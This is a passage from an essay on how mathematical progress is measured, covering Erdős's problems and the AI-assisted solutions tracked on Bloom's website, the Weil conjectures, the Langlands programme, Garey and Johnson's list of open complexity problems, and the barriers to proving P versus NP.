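Erdős's best-known success concerns arithmetic progressions, which are runs of equally spaced numbers such as 5, 11, 17, 23. From the numbers 1 to 14 one can choose eight (1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13 and 14) so that no three of them are equally spaced, but one can't choose nine. Let r(k, N) be the most numbers one can choose from 1 to N while avoiding k equally spaced ones. In 1936 Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured that for every k,

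r(k, N) / N → 0 as N → ∞.

In other words, any set that keeps a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, contains progressions of every length.

Klaus Roth proved the case k = 3 in 1953. Suppose a set contains a share δ of the numbers up to N. Either it is spread so evenly that it has about as many three-term progressions as a random set would, or it correlates with some periodic pattern, which Fourier analysis can detect. In the second case, the set's share is noticeably larger than δ on some long progression, and Roth repeats the argument there. The share can't exceed 1, so the first case must eventually occur. This method fails for four terms because a set can correlate with no periodic pattern and still have a very different number of four-term progressions from a random set.

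Erdős offered $1,000 for the general case. Endre Szemerédi proved it for four terms in 1969 and for every length in 1975, and collected the money. Graham told Quanta Magazine that Szemerédi took up the problem because "he said he could certainly use the money". This is some evidence that the prize influenced what he worked on, though it is a friend's recollection from decades later.

Szemerédi's proof relied on what became his regularity lemma, which concerns networks of points joined by lines. It says that the points of any large network can be divided into a limited number of groups so that, between most pairs of groups, the lines are spread almost as if at random. Combinatorialists and computer scientists now use the lemma routinely. In 1977 Hillel Furstenberg gave a second proof by turning the question into one about how often a moving system returns to where it has been. Around 2000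 Timothy Gowers gave a third, which extended Roth's Fourier analysis to detect more complicated patterns. In 2004 Ben Green and Terence Tao combined ideas from all three proofs to show that the primes contain progressions of every length, even though the primes' share of the whole numbers shrinks to zero.

Erdős paid only for the first proof of Szemerédi's theorem. Furstenberg and Gowers later proved it again by new methods, which have probably influenced mathematics at least as much as Szemerédi's. A count of Erdős's open problems would have fallen by one in 1975, but the later proofs would not have changed it because the problem was already solved.

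### Bloom's website and the AI solutions

For decades nobody knew how many of Erdős's problems were still open. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, a number theorist now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them for his own use and put a couple of hundred online. He had to decide what Erdős meant when the wording was unclear. He hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" that would show the limits of what mathematicians know. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, some because somebody had rediscovered an old proof.

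"Open" on the site means only that Bloom knows of no solution. Many of the problems had already been solved in papers that never mention Erdős, and AI systems first helped by finding those papers. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney found that ChatGPT could point him to a forgotten solution. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine more problems and partial progress on ten others, which they describe in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). When an OpenAI executive presented the finds as new solutions, Bloom objected that the model had found existing papers he didn't know about. According to Scientific American, AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved by early 2026, mostly by searching the literature.

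People can easily mistake an old answer for a new one. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof of Erdős problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. He believed this was the first Erdős problem an AI had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had already settled the question in a 1977 paper.

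Barreto and Price had better luck on 4 January 2026 with problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof. But the problem had another difficulty. Roughly, it asks whether there are whole numbers a, b and n such that

a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!

where a and b are sizeable fractions of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a given multiple of log n. If a may equal n, the answer is trivial, since both sides are then n! b!. The users of Bloom's site had to reconstruct a version that Erdős could plausibly have meant. Tao wrote that the AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously and in its "spirit", although people had found similar results with similar proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) classes it as a minor problem that yielded to known methods.

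The answer to Problem 741 depends on which definition of the "density" of a set of whole numbers is used. An agent built by Google DeepMind disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, but the statement stayed open under a third. The site marks the problem as solved.

Tao started a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, counted its entries up to 30 June 2026:

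| What the AI did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Worked without significant human help, and nobody found a comparable result in the literature | 57 |
| Worked without significant human help, and a comparable result turned up afterwards | 24 |
| Worked without significant human help, building on a comparable result already known | 37 |
| Collaborated with people who contributed significantly | 116 |
| Searched the literature | 77 |
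| Formalized a proof or result | 184 |

One problem can appear in several rows, and the entries include partial, incorrect and unverified answers, so these figures are not counts of solved problems. The wiki also doesn't record how many problems people tried without success.

Two DeepMind studies do give the number of attempts. In the first, from January 2026, researchers ran Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom had labelled open, and settled 13. *From Solvers to Research* counts five of these as seemingly new solutions and eight as old ones found in the literature, while Quanta Magazine counts four and nine. The second study, from May, reported that an agent had resolved 9 of 353. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the 353 were formal statements, some of which were variants or parts of the same problem. The nine belonged to seven problems, of which the agent had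 unambiguously settled four.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a more significant result than most of AI's earlier solutions. Bloom said that many of the problems AI had solved before were obscure until his website made them popular. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only barely faster than n, and most mathematicians believed him. The model used algebraic number theory to construct arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, later used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of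 real numbers.

In August 2026 Bloom chose what he considered the hardest and most interesting of the problems still open. He and Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, turned them into 68 conjectures stated in Lean. Any solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. With one attempt and $300 of computing per conjecture, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and four other models settled none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought the total to five. In October OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which covered many of the remaining conjectures. By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

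One of the five was problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two, 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹, have this property, with N = 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős asked whether N must be at least some fixed multiple of 2ⁿ. The best construction people had found had N at about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that the answer is no, because for any ε > 0 there are such sets with N ≤ ε2ⁿ. The cheaper of its two successful attempts cost $405, a little less than the $500 bounty that ErdosTasks, a website for AI agents working on the problems, gives for it. But Epoch spent over $220,000 on all its attempts to get those five solutions.

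### What a falling count measures

On 31 October 2025, Bloom's site had 1,105 problems, of which 685 were open. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* charts a snapshot from 17 October 2026, when 645 of 1,221 were open. The number of open problems therefore fell by only 40 in a year that included the unit distance result and the disproof of problem 1. The number of solved problems rose by 156, but Bloom added 116 problems in the meantime, and some of those may have already been solved when he added them.

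The count of open problems falls when somebody finds a solution in an old paper, when users agree on a reading of a problem that has an easy answer, or when somebody proves something new. It gives the unit distance conjecture and problem 728 equal weight. It also depends on which questions attract attention. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) samples 50 claims about open problems from AI-assisted papers, and 14 of them are explicitly related to Erdős. His problems are overrepresented relative to their importance because AI companies had noticed that one website collected hundreds of short, clear questions, mostly in areas where language models do well.

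Bloom's 68 conjectures are a better measure of progress than the whole site. He chose them before anyone had solved them, a computer checks every answer, and he tried to make them independent, so that solving one wouldn't also solve several others. Seventeen solutions within three months is very strong evidence that AI can now prove hard theorems. It is weaker evidence about the state of number theory and combinatorics, because the selection reflects Erdős's and Bloom's tastes. For example, seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, and both men like this topic.

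Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. Erdős was good at both, but he rarely built theories. Two of the largest developments in mathematics since 1950 were mostly theory, and neither had appeared on a list of open problems.

### The Weil conjectures

In 1949 the French mathematician André Weil published some conjectures about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Take y² = x³ + x + 1 and keep only the remainders after division by 5, so that x and y are each 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The equation then has 8 solutions, or 9 if one includes, as geometers do, a point at infinity. For every m there is a larger number system with 5ᵐ elements that contains this one, and one can count the solutions there too. The count is

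Nₘ = 5ᵐ + 1 − αᵐ − βᵐ,

where α and β are two complex numbers with α + β = −3 and αβ = 5. Since α² + β² = 9 − 10 = −1, there are 25 + 1 + 1 = 27 solutions in the system with 25 elements. Counting to 9 is therefore enough to know all the other counts. Moreover, α and β both have absolute value √5, which keeps Nₘ close to 5ᵐ + 1.

Weil connected these counts to the shape formed by the same equation's complex solutions. Here that shape is the surface of a doughnut, which is in one piece, has two independent loops, and encloses one cavity. The formula correspondingly has one term equal to 1, two terms αᵐ and βᵐ, and one term 5ᵐ. Weil had proved that this correspondence holds for all curves. He conjectured that for smooth shapes of any dimension d, the counts again come from a fixed collection of complex numbers. These would fall into groups numbered 0 to 2d, with as many numbers in group i as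 the corresponding complex shape has i-dimensional holes. In a system with p elements, every number in group i should have absolute value p^(i/2).

The conjectures are statements to be proved, but the natural way to prove them required a definition. The solutions in the system with p elements are exactly the points that stay fixed when one raises their coordinates to the power p. Topologists had a formula that counts the fixed points of a map from what it does to the holes in a shape. Most of the conjectures would follow if one could define a hole in a finite number system, where the points are isolated and there is no shape to look at.

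Alexander Grothendieck set out to supply the definition, and in the late 1950s he began to rebuild algebraic geometry. He replaced its basic objects with schemes, which let geometers treat equations over the whole numbers, the complex numbers and finite systems in the same way. With Michael Artin and others he then developed étale cohomology, a theory that gives the right number of holes. By the mid-1960s he had used it to prove all of Weil's conjectures except the one about absolute values. Bernard Dwork had already proved part of them in 1960 by an unrelated method. Grothendieck's work takes up thousands of pages, and very little of it is about counting solutions. Number theorists have used it ever since on questions that Weil never asked, and Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on it.

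Grothendieck had a plan for the last conjecture as well. He formulated some "standard conjectures" about the smaller shapes contained in a given shape. They would have implied Weil's, and would also have supported a theory of "motives", a common source for the various ways of counting holes. Then in 1973 his former student Pierre Deligne proved the last conjecture without them. Deligne first showed, for shapes of even dimension d, that the numbers α in the middle group satisfy a bound that is slightly too weak:

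|α| ≤ p^(d/2 + 1/2).

He then applied this bound to the product of k copies of the shape. The product has dimension kd, and αᵏ is one of its numbers, so |α|ᵏ ≤ p^(kd/2 + 1/2). Taking the k-th root gives

|α| ≤ p^(d/2 + 1/(2k)),

and since k can be as large as one likes, |α| ≤ p^(d/2). A symmetry among the numbers gives the opposite inequality. To get the weak bound in the first place, Deligne adapted a technique that Robert Rankin had used in 1939 in a different part of number theory.

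Deligne's proof disappointed Grothendieck, who had wanted Weil's last conjecture to follow from the theory of motives and so show that the theory was right. Grothendieck compared his way of working to opening a nut by soaking it until the shell gives way in the hand, where other people would use a hammer and chisel. Deligne had solved the problem without the theory, which left the standard conjectures as far from proof as before and removed the most obvious reason to work on them. In *Récoltes et Semailles*, a long memoir of the 1980s, Grothendieck accused his former students of burying his programme.

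The accusation seems mostly unfair. Deligne's proof makes sense only within étale cohomology, and in 1980 he turned its method into a general theory that geometers now use every day. But Grothendieck was right that a solution can arrive before the understanding people hoped to gain from it. Weil's conjectures were most useful as a test that Grothendieck's theory could fail. Without them, he could have written thousands of pages of definitions and had no way to show a sceptic that they were the right ones.

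### The Langlands programme

In January 1967 Robert Langlands, then 30, sent Weil a 17-page handwritten letter. If Weil did not want to read it as speculation, Langlands wrote, "I am sure you have a waste basket handy". The letter proposed a correspondence between two subjects that had seemed far apart: automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions, and the symmetries among the roots of polynomial equations.

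An example that mathematicians already knew gives the flavour. Multiply out the infinite product

q (1 − q)² (1 − q¹¹)² (1 − q²)² (1 − q²²)² (1 − q³)² (1 − q³³)² ⋯ = q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + ⋯

and write a(p) for the number in front of qᵖ. Then for every prime p other than 11, the equation y² + y = x³ − x² has exactly p − a(p) solutions modulo p. For p = 5 that makes 5 − 1 = 4, which one can check by hand. The product comes from the theory of automorphic forms, and nothing about it suggests that it has anything to do with the equation.

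Langlands's proposals imply many statements of this sort, and hundreds of mathematicians have worked on them since. Nobody could have put the programme on a list in 1960, because the objects it connects did not yet have the general definitions it needs. Some still lacked them in 1979, when Langlands had to postulate a group that would make the correspondence work in full generality, without being able to construct it. Yet the programme is closely tied to Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles proved by showing that a large class of equations correspond to automorphic forms, as in the example. Wiles received the Wolfskehl Prize for proving the theorem, but number theorists were at least as pleased that he had established the correspondence for these equations.

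### Gowers, Thurston and Tao on what problems are for

Gowers, whose own work grew out of Szemerédi's theorem, defended Erdős's kind of mathematics in "The Two Cultures of Mathematics" (2000). He wrote that some mathematicians think the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, while others think the point of understanding mathematics is to become better at solving problems. Most would agree with both statements to some extent, but Gowers thought that the first group had more prestige and looked down on combinatorics as a collection of unrelated puzzles. He replied that general principles and methods, illustrated by its theorems, give combinatorics a structure, and that outsiders miss it because nobody states these principles as theorems.

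His example was a problem Erdős had worked on. How many people must a party have before it is certain to include k people who all know one another, or k who are all strangers? For k = 3 the answer is 6. In general, it was known to lie between about (√2)ᵏ and 4ᵏ, and Gowers had spent months failing to narrow the gap. He admitted that the problem might look like a mere puzzle, but he expected an improvement to require a real advance in understanding. In 2023 Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe replaced the 4 with a slightly smaller number. The new number matters little in itself, but other mathematicians quickly simplified the method and extended it to related problems, as Gowers would have predicted.

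His defence works well for this problem and for Szemerédi's theorem. It is much weaker for problem 728 and the many others that standard techniques solved once somebody looked at them. Gowers's argument doesn't require every problem to lead to further mathematics, but anyone who measures progress by counting solved problems has to know which ones did, and that usually becomes clear only years later.

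The American geometer William Thurston argued in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He thought, for example, that people argued about the 1976 computer proof of the four colour theorem less because they doubted the result than because they wanted to understand why it was true. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) quotes his view that success depends on "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly".

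Thurston's main evidence was his own career. In the 1970s he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years nearly everyone else had left the field. People told him he was killing the field and advised graduate students to stay away from it. Thurston insisted that plenty of good questions remained. He blamed himself for writing papers that only experts could follow and for giving others little to build on. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he spent far more time explaining his ideas and proved fewer theorems himself, and that field grew.

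This is only Thurston's account, and the two fields differed in more than how well he explained his work. But something similar has now happened with Erdős's problems. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who estimates that he has solved a few dozen of them, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying: "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore". The same article describes people without mathematics jobs who enjoy the problems more than ever. Still, in both cases, a rising number of solutions did not guarantee that experts would stay.

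In "What is good mathematics?" (2007), Tao listed some twenty things the phrase could mean, from solving a major problem to good teaching, and declined to choose among them. He argued that good mathematics of one kind tends to produce the other kinds. His example was Szemerédi's theorem, where a puzzle about whole numbers led to new theory, unexpected connections and the result about primes. If that is typical, it hardly matters which kind one measures. But Tao chose a famous success, where one would expect to find several kinds together, and most of the 1,221 problems on Bloom's site have no such history.

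By 2026 Tao himself thought, applying Goodhart's law, that solved problems might stop being a usable proxy for the other goals of mathematics. The proxy worked as long as people had to develop techniques, train students and explain themselves in order to solve anything hard, but an AI system can produce a correct proof without doing any of this. Tao divides the path from an open problem to settled knowledge into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. AI has sped up the first two enormously, and he expects proofs to pile up before the later ones. His rule of thumb is that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

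The evidence so far is mixed. People put techniques from the unit distance proof to use within weeks, but work on Problem 1 has moved more slowly. The disproof passed Lean's checks, and Bloom, while trying to understand it, found that it looked more natural when he rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points). He and Adamczewski still call such write-ups placeholders until experts prepare proper papers. The catalogue of OpenAI's October release groups it into 372 families of results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the release, if and when they understand them. Bloom's database records whether a problem is solved and whether the solution has a Lean proof, but not whether anyone understands it.

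## Problem lists in theoretical computer science

Erdős's problems have little in common except their author. By contrast, in 1979 Michael Garey and David Johnson, researchers at Bell Labs, published a list of computational tasks with the same open question about each. The question comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need, and uses three terms that the field had adopted only a few years earlier.

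### P, NP and NP-completeness

A problem is in the class P if some program solves every case of size n in at most about nᵏ steps, where k is a fixed number. Theorists call this polynomial time and use it as a rough definition of "fast". For n = 100, n² is ten thousand, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A computer that takes a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to take 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a program can check evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. One example is whether a given map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring regions always differ. Nobody knows a fast way to answer this for every map, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each border. Every yes-or-no problem in P is also in NP, since a program that can find the answer doesn't need the evidence. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose "yes"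 answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

Theorists compare problems by translating one into another. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes a logical formula true. The problem of colouring a map with three colours, so that no two neighbouring regions share one, can be translated into SAT. Each region A gets three variables, "A is red", "A is green" and "A is blue", and the formula requires that every region has at least one of the colours and that no two neighbours share one. Some choice makes the formula true exactly when the map has such a colouring, so a fast program for SAT would also colour maps fast.

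In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that every problem in NP translates into SAT in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP translates into it in this way. To prove that another problem in NP is NP-complete, one translates a known NP-complete problem into it. Richard Karp did this for 21 problems in 1972, and other researchers have since added thousands. If any NP-complete problem is in P, they all are, and P = NP.

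### Garey and Johnson's twelve problems

Garey and Johnson's textbook, *Computers and Intractability*, catalogues more than 300 NP-complete problems, and ends with twelve problems that nobody could prove to be either NP-complete or in P. This is how they stood in December 2026:

| Problem | What it asks | Fate | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph isomorphism | Are two networks identical apart from the names of their points? | Open | |
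| Subgraph homeomorphism | Does a network contain a fixed pattern, if paths may stand in for the pattern's lines? | In P | Robertson and Seymour, 1995 |
| Graph genus | Can one draw a network without crossings on a surface with k handles? | NP-complete | Thomassen, 1989 |
| Chordal graph completion | Can one add at most k lines so that every cycle of four or more points has a shortcut? | NP-complete | Yannakakis, 1981 |
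| Chromatic index | Are k colours enough to colour a network's lines so that lines that meet differ? | NP-complete | Holyer, 1981 |
| Spanning tree parity | If the lines come in pairs, can a tree reach every point using both or neither of each pair? | In P | Lovász, 1980 |
| Partial order dimension | Can k complete rankings together define a given partial ordering? | NP-complete | Yannakakis, 1982 |
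| Three-processor scheduling | Can three machines finish a set of jobs by a deadline, if some jobs must wait for others? | In P | An OpenAI model, 2026 |
| Linear programming | Can a set of linear inequalities all hold at once? | In P | Khachiyan, 1979 |
| Total unimodularity | Does every square block of a matrix have determinant 0, 1 or −1? | In P | Seymour, 1980 |
| Composite number | Is a whole number the product of two smaller ones? | In P | Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, 2002 |
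| Minimum length triangulation | Can one join up a set of points into triangles with lines of total length at most L? | NP-complete | Mulzer and Rote, 2006 |

Researchers settled half of the twelve problems within three years and were already using the list to measure progress. *An Appraisal of Computational Complexity for Operations Researchers* (Lenstra, Rinnooy Kan and van Emde Boas, 1982) organised its survey of the field around what had happened to them. By 2006, five of the problems were known to be in P, five were known to be NP-complete and two were open, and those counts did not change for twenty years.

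When jobs have precedence constraints and each takes one unit of time, there is a fast method for scheduling them on two machines, and the problem is NP-complete if the number of machines is part of the input. Neither result settles the case of exactly three machines. In *Two Open Problems in Precedence Constrained Scheduling*, Lenstra and Rinnooy Kan named this case as one of the two prominent open questions in their area. Das and Wiese still described it as open in January 2025, in *A simpler QPTAS for scheduling jobs with precedence constraints*.

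The table's entry for this problem rests on OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow had an AI model compile a catalogue of the theoretical results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists "Polynomial-time scheduling on three identical machines". That result's title doesn't mention jobs that must wait for others, but it almost certainly refers to them. Without such constraints, jobs of equal length are trivial to schedule, and the problem for jobs of unequal length is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm would have proved P = NP. This entry is less certain than the others because OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof "could have issues".

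Graph isomorphism appears to be still open, but theorists have made substantial progress on it since 1979 that the table's "open" label doesn't show. László Babai's algorithm, which he announced in 2015 and corrected in 2017, takes about 2 to the power (log n)³ steps, which is more than any polynomial but far less than 2ⁿ. Theorists also have strong evidence that the problem is not NP-complete, because if it were, a hierarchy of complexity classes that they believe to be distinct would collapse.

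### Why this list measured well

Garey and Johnson's problems met three of the four conditions for a good yardstick better than Hilbert's did. Each was to classify a precisely defined problem, so nobody had to work out what the question meant. The possible answers and the form of a solution were known in advance. A researcher could show that a problem was in P by giving an algorithm and proving it fast, or show that it was NP-complete by translating a known NP-complete problem into it. The problems were also clearly relevant, since the book was about telling NP-complete problems from those in P.

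A problem on the list could also be neither in P nor NP-complete. Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that NP contains such problems if P ≠ NP. *and then there were two* (2011), a blog post about the list, describes the twelve problems as candidates for this intermediate class. But a proof that one of them belongs there would also prove P ≠ NP, because the class is empty if P = NP. If graph isomorphism is intermediate, its row will stay open at least until somebody proves P ≠ NP.

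The list's coverage was weaker. It had no separate entry for factoring numbers, although online encryption came to depend on the difficulty of doing so. The 2002 algorithm for composite numbers doesn't help with factoring, because it can tell that a number has factors without finding them. The list also omitted the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, which became one of the field's main subjects in the 1990s.

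Each solved problem counts as one, though the solutions also differed in the effort they took and in their practical use. Ian Holyer's proof about colouring the edges of a graph is three pages long, while Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's algorithm came from a series of more than twenty papers that developed a theory of how graphs contain one another. Leonid Khachiyan's algorithm for linear programming was a theoretical landmark, but hardly anyone used it, because engineers already had the simplex method, which dates from the 1940s and is slow only in contrived cases.

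The list could be so uniform because Cook, Levin and Karp had already developed the concept of NP-completeness. Nobody could have written it ten years earlier, before that concept existed.

At the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), researchers present short open problems, and some offer a small reward from their own money. In 2003 Manfred Warmuth offered $600 for the answer to a question about compressing training data. He asked whether a learner picking a rule from a family with VC dimension d can always discard all but some fixed multiple of d examples and still recover the labels of the discarded ones. VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a family of rules is. In 2015 Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved that keeping a number of examples that depends only on d is enough. Their proof settled a question from 1986, but the number grows exponentially with d, so it did not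 answer Warmuth's question.

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, took a more personal approach in "Ten Semi-Grand Challenges for Quantum Computing Theory" (2005). As the title suggests, he wanted problems bigger than a typical paper and smaller than P versus NP. Problems of that size suit a list that people hope to see change within a career, but an author has to guess which problems are that size.

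### Fifty years without a solution

P versus NP is stated as precisely as any problem in Garey and Johnson's table, and it is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. It has been listed as open since Cook posed it in 1971. But theorists now understand it far better than they did then, mostly because of three theorems, called barriers, about which kinds of proof cannot work.

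Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found the first barrier, relativization, in 1975. Diagonalization was the standard way to show that a problem is hard. One lists all the fast programs and defines a problem whose answer on the first input differs from the first program's output, whose answer on the second input differs from the second's, and so on, so that no fast program can solve it. The argument only requires running programs and reversing their answers, so it works equally well if every program may consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers some fixed type of question in one step.

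Baker and colleagues described two oracles that give opposite results. The first can solve any problem that needs only a polynomial amount of memory. With access to it, fast programs can do everything that NP can, so P = NP. For each length n, the second oracle accepts either one string of n bits or none, and the problem is to determine whether it accepts one. If it does, a single query with that string confirms it, so the problem is in NP. But a fast program has time to try only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ possible strings, so P ≠ NP. A proof that works for every oracle would have to give the same answer in both cases, so no such proof can settle whether P = NP.

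In the 1980s researchers turned to circuits, networks of simple logical operations. If some problem in NP needs circuits larger than any polynomial, then P ≠ NP. The usual plan was to find a property that the hard problem has and nothing with a small circuit has. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed in 1994 that in nearly all the successful proofs, most randomly chosen functions also had the property, and a program could check for it fairly quickly, given the function's full table of values. They called such arguments natural proofs.

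The property used in a natural proof is an efficient test for randomness, since random functions usually have it and functions with small circuits never do. But cryptographers believe that some functions with small circuits look random to every efficient test, and much of modern encryption depends on this. If they are right, no natural proof can show that a problem in NP needs large circuits.

The third barrier, algebrization, applies to a technique that had overcome the first. Around 1990 several researchers, including Fortnow, learned to replace logical formulas with polynomials. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and the variables can then take values other than 0 and 1. This led to important theorems that fail for some oracles, which raised hopes for P versus NP. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended oracles to allow for such polynomials. They showed that the new theorems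 hold for all the extended oracles but that P versus NP still has different answers for different ones, so the polynomials alone are not enough to settle it.

Each barrier theorem gives a test for proposed proofs about P versus NP, and experts can reject most attempts by asking how they would get past the barrier. None of the theorems shows that the problem is unsolvable. A count of solved problems omits these theorems because nobody had posed the questions they answer in 1971, and P versus NP remained open after each one. On Dellsén's account of progress as understanding, they clearly count as progress, much as learning that a pendulum's mass doesn't affect its period does.

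### Asking the experts

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tried another way of measuring progress on P versus NP by asking theorists in 2002, 2012 and 2019 what they thought the answer would be.

| Year | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61% | 9% |
| 2012 | 152 | 83% | 9% |
| 2019 | 124 | 88% | 12% |

The remaining respondents had no opinion or gave another answer, such as that P ≠ NP can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of mathematics. In 2019, 99% of the people Gasarch considered experts on the problem chose P ≠ NP.

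Nearly all of the apparent growth in confidence that P ≠ NP across Gasarch's polls comes from fewer respondents abstaining. Among those who picked a side, 87% chose P ≠ NP in 2002, 90% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. The respondents were also volunteers, and not the same people each time. Gasarch also asked when the problem would be solved. About half of the respondents in 2012 expected a solution before 2100, and about two-thirds did in 2019, although nobody had come close to a proof in between.

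A poll can reflect things that a list of problems misses, such as the effect of a barrier or of decades of failed attempts to find a fast algorithm, but it measures only belief. Gasarch wrote notes on why people believe P ≠ NP, and two years later, in November 2026, he posted them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* because they had become dated. One reason was that many people had looked for a fast algorithm for SAT and failed. Another, which he found more convincing, was that such an algorithm would put every problem in NP into P. He called neither a proof.

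### Autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of proofs, which covered problems in theoretical computer science as well as many of Erdős's problems. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, unless P = NP, the best known approximation algorithms for many problems are the best possible. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reported that three computer scientists had heard rumours of this proof and hurried to publish a milestone of their own.

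Some of the results contradicted what most experts believed. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies. Since the 1960s the standard algorithm has taken about n log n steps for n measurements, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven showed how to multiply two n-digit numbers in about as many. Most experts thought neither task could be done in fewer steps, but OpenAI's model found faster algorithms for both. Aaronson gives the new time for the Fourier transform as n (log n)^0.9999999999999 and doesn't expect anyone to use the algorithm. It would save one per cent of the steps only if n were so large that its logarithm had billions of digits. Anyone who had listed either question in September would probably have asked for a proof that n log n is optimal, and the answer would have been a refutation, as it was for several of Hilbert's problems.

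Experts were also wrong about the exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It says that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard form of SAT with n variables, takes at least 2 to the power cn steps for some fixed c > 0. This is a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and researchers had used it as an assumption in proving that many other problems are hard. In late October OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial multiplied by

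2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which makes the hypothesis false but does not come close to putting 3-SAT in P. The theorems that assumed the hypothesis are still valid, but they are no longer evidence that the problems they cover are hard.

The record for matrix multiplication had been a popular measure of progress because it is a single number that can only go down. It is the best proven upper bound on ω, the smallest exponent for which two n × n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n to the power ω steps. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists the records. Volker Strassen lowered the bound from 3 to below 2.808 in 1969, and by 1990 it was below 2.376. Over the next 34 years it fell by only another 0.005. OpenAI's October release then proved that ω is at most 9/4, and a second paper in November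 proved that it is exactly 9/4. Extending the earlier trend would have given a record of about 2.37 for decades to come.

Many theorists had been extremely confident that ω = 2. Aaronson had not, but he admits in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he never expected a proof that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than a proof that P ≠ NP. Theorists believed in the exponential-time hypothesis, the n log n bounds and ω = 2 partly because able people had tried to do better and failed, which is also part of why they believe P ≠ NP. The belief in P ≠ NP has more support, but after this autumn, the 99% agreement among experts in Gasarch's polls looks like weaker evidence than it did in 2019.

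### VP versus VNP

On 23 November, within a few hours of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI released Lean-verified proofs of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture is an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, and Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reports that many experts thought they would need to prove it before they could prove P ≠ NP.

The conjecture compares two ways to get a number out of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d),

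determinant = ad − bc,  permanent = ad + bc.

The determinant and the permanent of an n × n table are both computed from the same products. Each product multiplies n entries, with one from each row and one from each column, and there are n! ways to choose them. The permanent is the sum of all these products, and the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of them. The signs allow cancellations that make it possible to compute the determinant in about n³ steps, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps.

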